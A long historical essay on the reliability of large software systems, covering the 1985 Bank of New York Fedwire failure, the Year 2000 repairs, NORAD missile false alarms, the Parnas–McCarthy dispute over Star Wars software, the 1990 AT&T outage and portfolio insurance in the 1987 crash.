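Weizenbaum allowed that some large programs don't have this problem. DENDRAL, which worked on problems in chemistry, and Mathlab, which did applied mathematics, rested on theories that their makers could state. Programming errors aside, a user who thinks Mathlab has produced a wrong answer can check it against mathematical theory. Weizenbaum worried about programs that people had patched together until they worked. These programs need not be huge. In 1987 he said he didn't think anyone could properly understand Globus,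 a simulation of the world economy with about 10,000 lines of code, roughly a fifth the length of the average iPhone app in 2013.

### Opaque to whom?

In January 1980 Ronni Rosenberg, a master's student of Weizenbaum's at MIT, submitted a thesis, *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, that tried to define "incomprehensible". Rosenberg (1980) argued that whether a system is incomprehensible depends on what someone is using it for and the standards by which they judge it, rather than on the system alone. An airline's reservation system may be clear to the clerks who use it every day but baffling to the analysts who have to modify it.

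This makes Weizenbaum's claim easier to test, because the question becomes whether people can understand the particular things they need to know about a system. The clerk needs to know how to book a seat, and the analyst needs to know what else will change if she alters the booking rule. A passenger who loses his seat needs to know why, and perhaps neither the clerk nor the analyst can tell him.

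It also helps with the most obvious reply to Weizenbaum, that people safely rely on many things they do not understand. Eurozine gives plenty of examples. Engineers have used software to lay out microchips since the 1970s, and no one checks the billions of components by hand. Scotland's largest telescope, now over fifty years old, depends largely on one retired computer scientist who has taught himself the layers of its technology. A member of the team behind a leading entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict which films people would like, agreed that nobody could fully understand its blend of more than 800 models.

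The political theorist Langdon Winner thought this was true of modern life in general. In a passage of *Autonomous Technology* (1977) that opens Rosenberg's first chapter, he wrote that nobody can understand all the interconnections of a technological society any longer, and that people have to take it on faith that the parts usually work and that other specialists know what they are doing.

Rosenberg accepted that people could safely use some programs without understanding them. Users of MACSYMA, an enormous program that solved calculus problems, could ignore its code because calculus gave them an independent way to recognise a wrong answer. The danger came when users had no such check. They could then do the computer's work themselves or accept its output uncritically, and in practice they had little choice but to accept it. The mathematician John Kemeny, quoted in the thesis, remarked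 that a well-paid employee cannot justify spending a week on something a computer does in five minutes. Rosenberg called the result unjustified trust. It is hard to escape once an organisation has dismissed the people who knew how to do the work by hand.

Relying on something without understanding it seems reasonable when mistakes are noticeable and someone can fix them. An air passenger knows little about engines, but engineers understand them, and an engine failure is hard to miss. An error in a program that ranks loan applicants might go unnoticed for years.

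Rosenberg doubted that better programming would be enough. Butler Lampson of Xerox had said that a program's text completely defines the system, and he wanted to make systems clearer by improving the structure of the text. Rosenberg answered that a well-structured text can still implement a muddled decision about what to build. Proofs that a program is correct have a similar limit, because they show only that it matches its written specification, which may not describe what people wanted. An automatic proof could also be longer and harder to follow than the program, so users would have to trust two things they couldn't understand.

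The thesis used the Bank of America as a case. When designers set out to computerise the bank, they discovered that it had no complete set of rules. Staff had dealt with unusual transactions informally, case by case. The bank had to write rules for the computer, and its staff lost much of their freedom to make allowances for customers. Rosenberg regretted this, but the case also counts against Weizenbaum's first consequence, because computerisation, at least at first, forced the bank to write down some of its criteria for the first time.

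### The Bank of New York, November 1985

In 1985 the Bank of New York was one of four institutions that handled most trades in United States government debt for the major Wall Street brokers. It received securities from the seller's side and passed them on to the buyer's side over Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's electronic network. Money left the bank's account at the Federal Reserve as soon as securities arrived and came back when the bank sent them on, so the account was often briefly overdrawn during the day.

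Ennis and Price (2015) describe the failure in *Discount Window Lending*. On Wednesday 20 November the bank handled a record number of transfers. Its recently installed software had a flaw that made it fail at 32,000 transactions, which damaged the database of accounts and transactions. That figure is close to 32,767, the largest number that a common type of computer counter can hold, so the cause may simply have been a counter that reached its limit. On Thursday, securities kept arriving and the bank kept paying for them, but it could not tell the Federal Reserve where to send them.

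| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday, early morning | The bank tells the New York Fed that it is still finishing Wednesday's work, which seems routine |
| 11:30 a.m. | The New York Fed learns of a software problem, but not yet what it prevents |
| 2:15 p.m. | The overdraft has passed $20 billion |
| 8:30 p.m. | The overdraft is nearly $30 billion; a trickle of transactions is getting through |
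| Friday, 2:15 a.m. | The money side of Fedwire closes, hours late, and the bank borrows $22.6 billion overnight |
| Friday, 11 a.m. | The bank has run up another $2 billion; the New York Fed stops accepting securities for it for about an hour and a half |

The loan was one and a half times the bank's total assets and the largest the Federal Reserve had ever made to a bank. Because the bank had also miscalculated its position, it overdrew its account by another $1 billion, bringing the total to $23.6 billion. Later on Friday the bank solved the problem and repaid the money, with $5 million in interest according to the Los Angeles Times' *Volcker Tells of $30-Billion Bank ‘Glitch’*.

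Paul Volcker (1985), the chairman of the Federal Reserve, testified to a House of Representatives subcommittee on 12 December that the scale and speed of transactions made computers necessary. He added that closing a key clearing operation in the middle of the day might, at worst, set off a chain reaction of losses. Weizenbaum had said much the same about systems that people cannot fully trust but cannot do without.

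In other ways the case does not fit his account. The software was new, and staff got it working again by the end of Friday. Responsibility did not disappear either. The bank's chairman, J. Carter Bacot, testified to Congress, and the bank bore the cost of financing about $25 billion of securities overnight without earning interest on them. The trouble was closer to the delay Wiener had described. People were able to understand the fault, but it took them most of a day, and the overdraft grew by billions in the meantime.

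Programmers can test software from outside, by feeding it inputs and checking the outputs, without knowing how it works. Eurozine compares this to taking a used car for a drive. A million such tests with 31,000 transactions each would not have caught the Bank of New York's flaw. Testing from outside works well when the testers guess correctly which circumstances matter, and that is easier if somebody knows how the program works.

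Another safeguard is to have separate teams write different programs for the same job, as aircraft makers do for the electronic controls that a plane cannot fly without. When three programs run together, two that agree can outvote the third. If each fails once in a thousand times, independently of the others, the chance that at least two fail together is 3p²(1 − p) + p³ with p = 0.001, or about three in a million. At the Bank of New York, a second machine running the same program would presumably have stopped at the same transaction, but a program by another team might have carried on. The failures may not be independent, though, because teams that work from the same mistaken instructions may well make the same mistake.

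Duplicate systems are also expensive. Volcker told the subcommittee that no system could be both "fail-safe" and commercially viable. To encourage better backups, he suggested charging a penalty rate on very large loans that a bank needs because of its own computer problems. On 19 May 1986 the Federal Reserve announced a policy for such cases in *Policy to deal with exceptionally large borrowings from discount window* (1986). Ennis and Price explain that the rate matters because a bank that expects a rescue has less reason to spend money on testing and backup sites.

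### The year 2000

The Bank of New York had to repair one recent fault, but at the end of the century banks had to change programs that were decades old. That was a much better test of Weizenbaum's second consequence.

Programmers in the 1960s and 1970s commonly stored only the last two digits of a year to save space. In 1999, a program could calculate the age of an account opened in 1965 as 99 − 65 = 34. In 2000, the same calculation would give 00 − 65 = −65, and the bank might charge interest for a negative number of years or reject the account. Some lenders met the problem early because a thirty-year mortgage signed in 1970 ran until 2000.

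The date arithmetic was trivial but hard to find. Dates appeared throughout the programs under names that only retired staff understood, and some organisations had lost the source code for programs they still ran. The cleaner of the two main repairs was to widen every year to four digits, but programmers then had to change every program that read the same file. They could instead leave the files alone and add a rule that treated 00 to 49 as 2000 to 2049 and 50 to 99 as 1950 to 1999. This was quicker, but it added another patch, which will fail in 2050 if anyone is still using it. Staff then set the clocks forward on test machines to see what broke, as Wall Street firms did together in the spring of 1999.

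Estimates of the worldwide cost of the Year 2000 problem ran from about $300 billion to $600 billion, with around $100 billion of it in the United States. The faults were scattered and mostly small. In Britain, some card terminals that HSBC supplied to shops began rejecting payments a few days before the new year because they checked dates four days ahead.

People still disagree about whether the money was well spent. Sceptics point out that countries such as Italy did much less and suffered little harm. Defenders say that the spending is why so little went wrong, and that countries which spent little had fewer old systems or used software that foreign suppliers had already repaired. The argument is hard to settle because nobody kept an unrepaired banking system running for comparison.

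Whichever side is right, Weizenbaum's claim that such systems become immune to change was too strong. Programmers altered a vast number of programs that no one fully understood, and the programs went on working. The programmers had unusual advantages, since everybody agreed on the right answer, the deadline could not move, and a test could show whether a repair had worked. A bank that wants to change how an old program judges borrowers has no agreed answer to check the result against. Still, fixing two missing digits cost hundreds of billions of dollars, which suggests that Weizenbaum was right that such systems are hard to change, though not that changing them is impossible.

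The repairs left most of the old programs in place. *More on the Systemic Risk of Bank IT Systems* (2015), a Naked Capitalism blog post and so a rough guide at best, gives an estimate that European banks spent £40 billion on information technology in the previous year, about £33 billion of it on patching and maintaining old systems. Banks in Turkey and Poland, which had been slower to install computers in the 1960s and 1970s, had less to patch.

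## Missile-warning computers and the Star Wars software dispute

The Bank of New York took most of a day to get its program working again, but American officers watching for Soviet missiles had half an hour at most. They too relied on large, troubled software. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the auditors of the United States Congress, counted 84 computers and over 10 million software instructions in the main system at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command. The system was about five years behind schedule.

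### Satellites, radar and conference calls

In 1980 a missile fired from the Soviet Union would have taken about 30 minutes to reach the United States. Satellites could detect the heat of its engine within seconds, and computers needed a few minutes to turn the signals into information an officer could use. About 15 minutes into the flight, radars in Alaska, Greenland and Britain could detect the missile itself. Because satellites and radars detected different physical effects, a fire or a flash of sunlight that caused a false alarm from a satellite was unlikely to cause one from a radar.

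NORAD's command post, under a mountain in Colorado, analysed sensor data and sent the results to other command posts. The most important were those of the Pentagon and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. These posts also received some sensor data directly, bypassing NORAD's computers.

When the data looked odd, officers at the command posts conferred. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), describes three levels of conference. Duty officers held a missile display conference to judge what the sensors had picked up. A threat assessment conference added more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and started precautions to protect the forces. A missile attack conference would have brought in the president.

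| Conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, to judge a possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

Officers considered a possible threat to North America about every five days in 1979, and every two or three days in early 1980. This practice teaches people to judge doubtful data calmly, but it may also teach them to assume that every alarm is false. Marshal Shulman, a State Department adviser, wrote in 1979 that "complacency" about false alerts disturbed him, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents.

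### Launch on warning

Launch on warning means firing missiles back when sensors report an attack, before any enemy warhead has exploded. The alternative is to absorb the attack and retaliate afterwards. Launch on warning gained support as missiles became accurate enough to destroy other missiles in their silos. If the Americans launched in time, the Soviet warheads would hit empty silos.

The time that remains for a decision is roughly

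decision time = flight time − time to confirm − time to get the missiles away

Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, estimated in 1975 that missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. Their report is among the documents published by the National Security Archive (2019). The table uses this estimate throughout, including for the Soviet side, and assumes that satellite data takes two minutes to arrive.

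| Attack | Flight time | Confirmation | Minutes left to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet land-based missiles | 30 | Satellites and radar, 15 | 8 |
| Soviet land-based missiles | 30 | Satellites only, 2 | 21 |
| Submarine missile aimed at Washington | 10 | Satellites only, 2 | 1 |
| American missiles in Europe aimed at the Soviet Union | 12 | Satellites only, 2 | 3 |

After a missile warning, officers would have only minutes to judge the data and reach the president, who would then have to decide whether to fight a nuclear war. At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon telephoned Colonel William Odom, a White House military aide, and reported a submarine missile off Oregon. The object was a spent rocket falling out of orbit. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) quotes him as wondering "how to use the remaining four or five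 minutes".

As the table shows, a government can gain the most time by not waiting for the radar, but it then gives up its best check on the satellites. The physicist Richard Garwin proposed a plan of this kind, in which the United States would launch about 50 unarmed missiles on the evidence of several satellites and arm them by coded command in flight. He calculated that random noise would almost never match the code. In *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (Borning, 1987), the computer scientist Alan Borning called the calculation correct in a narrow sense but very misleading, because it ignored everything else that might go wrong. For instance, Soviet officers would see 50 missiles coming and might fire back without knowing that they were unarmed.

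Officials disagreed for years about how far to rely on launch on warning. In 1969 a White House analyst said that half the initial reports from one type of radar were false. The Carter administration nevertheless put a version of launch on warning into the war plan. In 1979 Odom argued for removing it because the warning systems were "just not good enough". President Reagan later directed that the United States not rely on the option irrevocably, but leave Soviet planners uncertain whether it would be used. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, told Congress that the forces were in practice "operationally geared" for it. An opponent took the matter to court.

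### A moonrise, a test and a 46-cent chip

On 5 October 1960 the rising moon caused the new radar at Thule in Greenland to signal a massive missile attack with 99.9 per cent certainty.

A radar calculates distance from the time an echo takes to return. An echo from a missile at the edge of Thule's range, about 2,600 nautical miles, returns in about three hundredths of a second, and one from the moon in about two and a half seconds. The radar had sent out many more pulses before the moon's echo returned, so its computer matched the echo to a recent pulse and calculated a much shorter distance.

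According to Ray's *History of BMEWS, 1957-1964*, the Air Force required in 1957 that the system reject false alarms caused by meteors and the atmosphere. Nobody had thought of the moon. The station had started operating only four days earlier. Wright's *The Moon and Nuclear War* (2015) reports that some accounts have the staff calmly checking the system while others describe a "sense of panic", and that engineers found a reliable fix within weeks. The officers also had reason to doubt the warning because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York at the time.

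On 9 November 1979, NORAD's warning displays showed a mass Soviet attack. NORAD was using a simulated attack to test software on the same computers that ran the live warning system, and the simulation reached the live displays. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command plane, without the president on board. The alert lasted six minutes.

Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, but the National Security Archive's documents are less definite. NORAD's commander was unsure whether to blame human error, computer error or both, and later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate test computer, but the request failed for lack of funds. After the alarm it got a $16 million test centre. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to President Carter that the false alert was "fraught with a tremendous danger",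 and Washington called his message "inaccurate and unacceptable".

Seven months later, at 2:26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June 1980, SAC's screens showed two submarine-launched missiles on their way, and 18 seconds later they showed more. SAC called NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. SAC still told the crews of about 100 B-52 bombers to start their engines so that they could escape if the attack was real. SAC's screens cleared, then showed land-based missiles. After that, the Pentagon's screens showed submarine-launched missiles.

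The officers doubted the warning because the sensors showed no attack, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and displays at different command posts showed different attacks. They cancelled the alert after 3 minutes and 12 seconds, but a command plane in Hawaii still took off.

The fault was in the link between NORAD and the other posts. To confirm that the line was working, NORAD continually sent messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A 46-cent chip failed and turned some of the zeros into twos, so that 000 might become 002 or 200. NORAD's messages had no check for such errors. If each message had also carried the sum of its digits, a receiver that got 002 with a sum of 0 would have detected the error.

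On 6 June NORAD ran the same equipment to try to reproduce the error. The error recurred, and the bomber crews started their engines again. NORAD then removed the missile counts from the test message and added a display of its outgoing messages, which it had previously been unable to see. SAC told its duty officer to compare NORAD's report with the direct sensor data, under most conditions, before alerting the bombers.

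Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States was "in no way" close to nuclear war, because people had correctly judged the faulty data. GAO wrote that the false messages had "nearly caused an international crisis". Both judgments can be true, because Soviet forces might have noticed the American precautions and taken their own. Officials said there was no discernible Soviet reaction in June 1980 but would not rule one out in a future incident.

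### Petrov's guess

On 26 September 1983, the computer at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow reported that the United States had launched a missile, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, an officer on duty there, decided it was a false alarm, mainly because, as Physics Today recounts, he expected an American attack to be a barrage, not five missiles. He also distrusted the satellite system, and ground radar, which would have detected real missiles minutes later, showed nothing. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had probably caused the false alarm.

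Petrov was right, but his main reason would have failed him in NORAD's place in November 1979, when the false alarm showed a barrage.

It is also uncertain how near the world came to war. Petrov advised his superiors and had no power to launch anything. The National Security Archive calls Soviet strategy largely undocumented, though launch on warning had become more practical for Moscow by the early 1980s. The claim that Petrov personally prevented a nuclear war therefore goes beyond the evidence. In 1987, Borning could not find out whether Soviet warning systems had ever failed, and thought Moscow was unlikely to admit it if they had. Petrov's story became public only in the 1990s.

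### Why Borning feared a crisis

Borning agreed that the American alarms had come nowhere near causing a war. People had to judge each warning, they had enough time to notice the mistake, and the procedures called for confirmation by an independent system such as radar. He did not expect these protections to work as well in a crisis.

An invented calculation shows how much the circumstances matter. Suppose that a serious false alarm occurs on one day in 200, roughly the rate in 1979 and 1980, and that a real attack would always set off the alarm. In a quiet year an officer might put the chance of an attack on a given day at one in a million. When the alarm sounds, the chance that it is real is then about

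0.000001 / (0.000001 + 0.005) = 0.0002

or one in 5,000. During a confrontation, the same officer might think there is one chance in a hundred of an attack that day. The same alarm from the same machine then has a chance of about

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.005) = 0.67

of being real. The officer would be reasoning correctly both times, but in the confrontation would be much more likely to make a fatal mistake.

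Checking a warning against a second system helps a great deal if the two fail independently, but unrelated errors can still coincide. Borning recounted the night of 5 November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising, when American commanders in Europe received reports of unidentified jets over Turkey, 100 Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down, and a Soviet fleet moving through the Dardanelles. The supposed jets were a flock of swans, the fighters were escorting the Syrian president, the bomber had broken down, and the fleet was on an exercise. General Andrew Goodpaster reportedly feared that the reports might trigger NATO's war plan, which at the time meant a single massive nuclear attack.

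In a crisis, the two countries' forces would also become more tightly coupled. An American alert would lead to a Soviet one, which American sensors would detect and American officers might take as confirmation that the threat was real. Borning compared this with the mobilisations of 1914. Nobody could test the combined system in those conditions without creating a crisis.

### Perrow, his critics and Sagan's test

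In a footnote, Borning suggested that nuclear command systems might be prone to what the sociologist Charles Perrow called "normal accidents". In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in systems that have both complex interactions and tight coupling. Interactions are complex when parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot quickly see. Coupling is tight when a problem in one part spreads to others with little time to correct it. An assembly line is tightly coupled, but its workers can see how one step affects the next. A university has complex interactions, but there is time to correct a mistake in one department. A nuclear power station has both properties, so small faults can combine unexpectedly and spread before the operators understand them. Perrow called such accidents normal because they come from the design of the system,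 not because they happen often, and he argued that blaming the operator or a broken valve misses this.

On this theory, extra safety devices can increase the danger because they add connections. The June 1980 alarm reached SAC through a safety device, the messages that tested the line. Borning gave another example, the first space shuttle, which carried four main computers running identical software, so that one could fail safely, and a fifth with different software as a backup. The computers had to start in step. A programmer's repair of an earlier fault left a 1 in 67 chance that they would not, and this delayed the first launch.

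Perrow also saw a conflict in how to manage these systems. People facing unexpected combinations of faults need the freedom to improvise, but tight coupling requires them to follow central orders at once. He thought no organisation could do both well, and he recommended giving up nuclear weapons and nuclear power.

Researchers at Berkeley, among them Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, studied organisations that seemed to run dangerous operations safely. On an American aircraft carrier, planes land within moments of one another on a crowded deck full of fuel and weapons, yet serious accidents are rare. The Berkeley group credited constant training, duplicate staff and equipment, leaders who paid for safety, and a culture in which even a junior sailor could stop a landing. They found similar evidence in air traffic control. In their view, people in good organisations follow orders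 in routine work but defer to whoever knows most in an emergency.

These theories are hard to test against each other. Perrow predicted that accidents would happen but not when, so a period without accidents does not refute him, and one accident does not refute people who claim only that accidents can be made very rare. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan looked for evidence in near misses, examining how the American military had handled nuclear weapons. This seemed a favourable case for the Berkeley view, since no nuclear weapon had ever gone off by accident and the military had spent heavily on safety.

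Sagan found many more near misses than the public record had suggested. On 28 October 1962, near the end of the Cuban missile crisis, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile launched from Cuba towards Florida. The report was false because a test tape simulating such a launch was running just as a satellite came over the horizon. In 1979 NORAD again mixed a simulated attack with live warning data.

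Sagan concluded that the evidence fitted Perrow's theory better. He stressed how badly the organisations learned from their mistakes. According to the National Security Archive, he criticised defence officials for blaming a 46-cent chip or a person with the wrong tape instead of the design of the command system. He also found that an official message to NATO allies about the November 1979 alarm gave a false reason for the fighters' takeoff.

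The near misses do not settle the matter, because a supporter of the Berkeley view could count each one as a success: somebody always caught the error. NORAD's record of learning is stronger evidence, since the Berkeley view depends on organisations that study their errors honestly. NORAD did learn something from each alarm, and after June 1980, for example, its test messages could no longer look like attacks. But the next alarm usually had another cause. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, warned Carter that "another, unrelated malfunction" might someday produce a false alarm, and in 1985 GAO told Congress that false events "have not stopped".

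### Parnas resigns

In March 1983 Reagan called on scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The resulting programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), was meant to destroy Soviet missiles in flight with satellites, sensors and weapons. Critics called it Star Wars, and the name soon became widely used. One plan was to attack missiles while their engines were still burning, within about 90 seconds of launch. Software would therefore have to make most of the decisions, and a Pentagon study estimated that it would need 6 to 10 million lines of code.

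David Parnas, whose work on modular design had made large programs easier to manage, joined a $1,000-a-day panel advising the programme on its computers. He resigned on 28 June 1985 and explained why in eight short essays. He had worked on military aircraft software and said he had no objection to weapons in general. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985), he argued that nobody would ever be able to trust the programme's software.

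Parnas began by arguing that software lacks the continuity of most other engineered products. In a bridge or an amplifier working within its normal range, a small change in load or signal causes only a small change in response. If a bridge holds up under 10 tonnes and under 20, an engineer can be confident about 15. In software, a small change in input can have a large effect, so passing two tests doesn't show that a program will work in the cases between them. Engineers can test a simple switch completely because it has few possible states. Computer chips have a great many, but they consist mostly of copies of small circuits that engineers can test one at a time. Large programs have vast numbers of states and little repetition, so neither method works.

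In Parnas's experience, programmers made up for this by testing software in realistic conditions and repairing it in use. The Navy took programmers to ships by helicopter, and he described debugging notes written on the walls of trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam. The missile shield's builders, however, could not know in advance what Soviet warheads and decoys would look like, or which of their own satellites would survive the start of the battle. The only realistic test would be a nuclear war, which would be over before anyone could correct the program.

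Parnas also rejected the idea that the system could keep working after losing some of its parts. He had seen this succeed only under four conditions, none of which the shield met: engineers could predict likely failures from past experience, failures were rare and independent, there was spare capacity, and a missed deadline did no lasting harm.

Parnas thought the software was likely to contain "subtle but fatal errors". He concluded that because nobody could test it properly, the United States could never be confident that it had built a working shield. Borning added that if the government did not trust the shield, it would be unwise to give up its nuclear missiles, so the shield would not have made them obsolete.

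### McCarthy's reply

Commander James Offutt, an SDI official, said it was "probably true" that current programming methods would not be reliable. But he said SDI was a research programme and that computer simulation could provide a realistic test (Mohr, 1985, *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible*).

John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who named artificial intelligence, went further in drafts he wrote that summer. In *Computing for SDI* (1985) he argued that no law of computer science prevents even the most complex program from being made reliable. In his view, the talk of 10 million instructions was a guess, because nobody had yet chosen the sensors or weapons. Programmers already wrote emergency routines that were too dangerous to test for real. They could test the shield in simulations harsher than any real attack and prove parts of the program correct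 mathematically. He added that the Soviet devices for getting past the shield would also depend on untested software, and that the shield didn't have to be perfect to deter an attack.

McCarthy's example was the software of AT&T, the American long-distance telephone company. The country had changed over to electronic switching with a program about as long as SDI's and more complex. It had worked when AT&T turned it on, although nobody had tested it from end to end. The draft *Statement on SDI* (1985) put the AT&T program at nearly 50 million lines, so its size was perhaps a guess as well.

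McCarthy was right that no theorem rules out a reliable program of any given length. But Parnas's argument did not depend on such a theorem, because he was asking how anyone could know that this program was reliable. McCarthy's simulations partly address that question, since they can test the software under extreme stress, but only in situations that somebody has thought of. A simulation of the Arctic sky that left out the moon would not have revealed the fault at Thule.

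AT&T's telephone network was also an easier case than missile defense. Its engineers knew from decades of experience how telephone traffic behaves, they installed the switches one at a time over several years, and no enemy was trying to make calls fail.

Part of the dispute was over what the shield was for. Adams (1990), in *A Framework for Understanding the Strategic Defense Initiatives' Software Debates*, contrasts Parnas with Danny Cohen, who chaired the panel that Parnas had left. Parnas took Reagan's promise to make nuclear weapons obsolete literally, while Cohen thought that any progress towards a defence would be a major achievement. If the shield stopped 95 per cent of 10,000 incoming warheads, 500 would still land. Cohen could call that a success, since no Soviet planner could count on destroying any particular target, but under Reagan's promise it would be a catastrophe.

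The United States dropped the plan in the early 1990s without building the shield, so nobody found out whether the software would have worked.

### AT&T's bad afternoon

McCarthy's example, the telephone network, failed on 15 January 1990. Early that afternoon an AT&T switch in New York had a minor fault, notified the neighbouring switches, and took itself out of service for a few seconds to reset. When it recovered, it began sending them calls again. A few weeks earlier, AT&T had loaded new software into its 114 long-distance switches. When a switch running this software received a call from a recovering neighbour, it updated its records to show that the neighbour was back. If another call arrived from the same neighbour within about a hundredth of a second, before the update was complete, a misplaced instruction made the switch damage its own data. That switch then reset too, and when it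 recovered, it triggered the same fault in other switches.

The switches kept disabling one another in this way for about nine hours, and roughly half the calls attempted through AT&T failed. Engineers ended the failures by reducing message traffic between the switches, and the company went back to the older software.

The AT&T failure supports a point that Parnas and Borning both made, that changing a program is a common way of breaking it. Borning cited an estimate that a repair has a 20 to 50 per cent chance of introducing a new error. The failure does not disprove what McCarthy wrote in 1985, since the earlier software had worked and an update introduced the fault. AT&T had tested the update, but the fault appeared only when messages arrived very close together, as they would in a missile shield's computers throughout a battle. Having 114 switches gave little protection, because they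 all ran the same program.

The network was still very reliable by ordinary standards. If it had otherwise run perfectly for five years, nine bad hours would have left it working 99.98 per cent of the time. Telephone users could try again the next day, but a missile shield would have had to work during one half-hour, at a time the enemy would choose.

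## Trading programs that react to one another

AT&T's switches disabled one another because they all ran the same faulty program. Rival firms' programs can have a similar effect on one another, even if none is faulty, if each takes the others' output as its input.

In April 2011 a book about fly genetics that normally cost about $100 was on sale on Amazon for $23.6 million plus postage, as Trader (2013) recalls in *The Algorithms That Shape the World*. The biologist Michael Eisen, who had watched the price climb, worked out that two booksellers' programs were setting their prices from each other. One seller charged 0.9983 times its rival's price, to be slightly cheaper. The rival charged 1.270589 times the first seller's price, presumably because it didn't have the book and would have had to buy the other copy to fill an order. Each round therefore multiplied the price by about 1.268, which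 takes a $100 book past $23 million in 52 rounds.

Each rule made sense to the seller who chose it, and nobody lost anything because nobody bought the book. Trading programs react to one another through share prices in much the same way, but people's savings are traded at those prices.

### Selling because prices have fallen

Portfolio insurance, popular with American pension funds in the 1980s, was a way to gain from a rising share market while limiting losses in a falling one. A fund could get that protection from put options, which give their owner the right to sell at a fixed price. But McGraw Hill's textbook note *Two mysterious crashes* explains that too few people traded such options in 1987 to protect whole portfolios. The firm Leland O'Brien Rubinstein and its imitators sold a formula that was supposed to give the same protection through ordinary buying and selling.

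In a simplified form, the rule is

stock held = m × (portfolio value − floor)

The floor is the lowest value the fund is meant to reach, m is a fixed multiplier, and the rest of the fund stays in cash. A fund with a value of 100, a floor of 80 and m = 3 holds 3 × 20 = 60 in stock and 40 in cash. If share prices fall by 10 per cent, its stock is worth 54 and the portfolio 94. The rule now allows only 3 × 14 = 42 in stock, so the fund has to sell 12. After another 10 per cent fall, it has to sell a further 8.4.

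The fund sells when prices fall and buys when they rise, so it sells low and buys high, which costs money. If prices return to their starting level after the first sale, the fund ends up with about 98.7 instead of 100. These losses were supposed to add up to less than the price of an option, according to *Investigating the 1987 Stock Market Crash*, published by stories.finance and written by a former member of the staff that investigated the crash. The protection also depends on selling in time. With m = 3, if prices fall by more than a third before the fund can trade, its value drops below the floor.

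In general, a fund that holds S in stock has to sell (m − 1) × r × S after prices fall by a fraction r. With the numbers above, that is 2 × 0.1 × 60 = 12, or a fifth of its stock.

One fund can follow the rule without noticeably moving prices. But suppose many funds follow it and hold $60 billion of stock between them, and that every $1 billion of sales pushes prices down by 0.4 per cent (an invented figure). When prices fall by 1 per cent, the funds sell 2 × 0.01 × 60 = $1.2 billion, which pushes prices down by another 0.48 per cent. Each further fall forces them to sell again, and the total fall is about 1 + 0.48 + 0.48² + ... = 1/(1 − 0.48) = 1.92 per cent.

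| Stock held under the rule | Sales after a 1 per cent fall | Total fall in prices |
|---|---|---|
| $15 billion | $0.3 billion | 1.14 per cent |
| $60 billion | $1.2 billion | 1.92 per cent |
| $90 billion | $1.8 billion | 3.57 per cent |
| $125 billion | $2.5 billion | No limit until outside buyers step in |

Every row uses the same rule, and only the number of funds following it changes. A fund that tested the rule on past prices might well have found that it worked, because hardly anyone was using it when those prices were set.

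### 19 October 1987

On Monday 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell by 22.6 per cent, compared with 12.8 per cent on the worst day of the 1929 crash. President Reagan appointed the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988) to find out why the market had fallen. It is better known as the Brady Commission, after its chairman, the investment banker Nicholas Brady.

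It found that funds with $60 billion to $90 billion of shares were using portfolio insurance, more than four times as much as at the start of the year. Poor trade figures and a proposed tax on takeovers had started prices falling the previous Wednesday. By Friday's close prices were down about 10 per cent, and the insurers' formulas required at least $12 billion of sales, but the insurers had sold less than $4 billion. Over the weekend one adviser told a client to sell 70 per cent of its remaining shares on Monday. Other traders could work out that more selling was coming, and some sold first in the hope of buying back more cheaply.

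Most insurers sold futures rather than the shares themselves. These were contracts on the value of a whole share index at a later date, and traders in Chicago could buy and sell them faster and more cheaply than the shares in New York. Index arbitrage connected the two markets. When futures became cheaper than the shares behind them, arbitrageurs bought futures and sold shares, often by computer, and kept the difference. This usually keeps the two prices in line, but on 19 October it also carried the insurers' selling from Chicago to New York.

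Many shares had not yet opened for trading that morning, so the published index still contained their Friday prices, and futures looked very cheap by comparison. Arbitrageurs ordered sales of shares to exploit the gap, which existed partly because those prices were out of date. When the shares opened far lower, the arbitrageurs found they had sold for less than they expected and rushed to buy futures, which set off an hour-long rally.

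The insurers' selling then overwhelmed the rally. During the day they sold futures equivalent to about $4 billion of stock, over 40 per cent of futures trading excluding trades by the exchange's market makers. Three insurers also sold just under $2 billion of shares. One institution sold 13 baskets of shares worth nearly $100 million each before stopping at about two o'clock. Around the same time, the New York exchange's order system became too slow for arbitrage, and the link between the markets broke. Futures fell far below the price of shares, the gap deterred potential buyers of shares, and the Dow lost almost 300 points in the last hour and a quarter.

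Even so, the insurers had sold only a small fraction of what their formulas required. The Brady Commission concluded that they had relied on an "illusion of liquidity" (liquidity is the ease of selling without moving the price). Any one insurer could reasonably expect to sell quickly near the going price, but they could not all do so on the same day.

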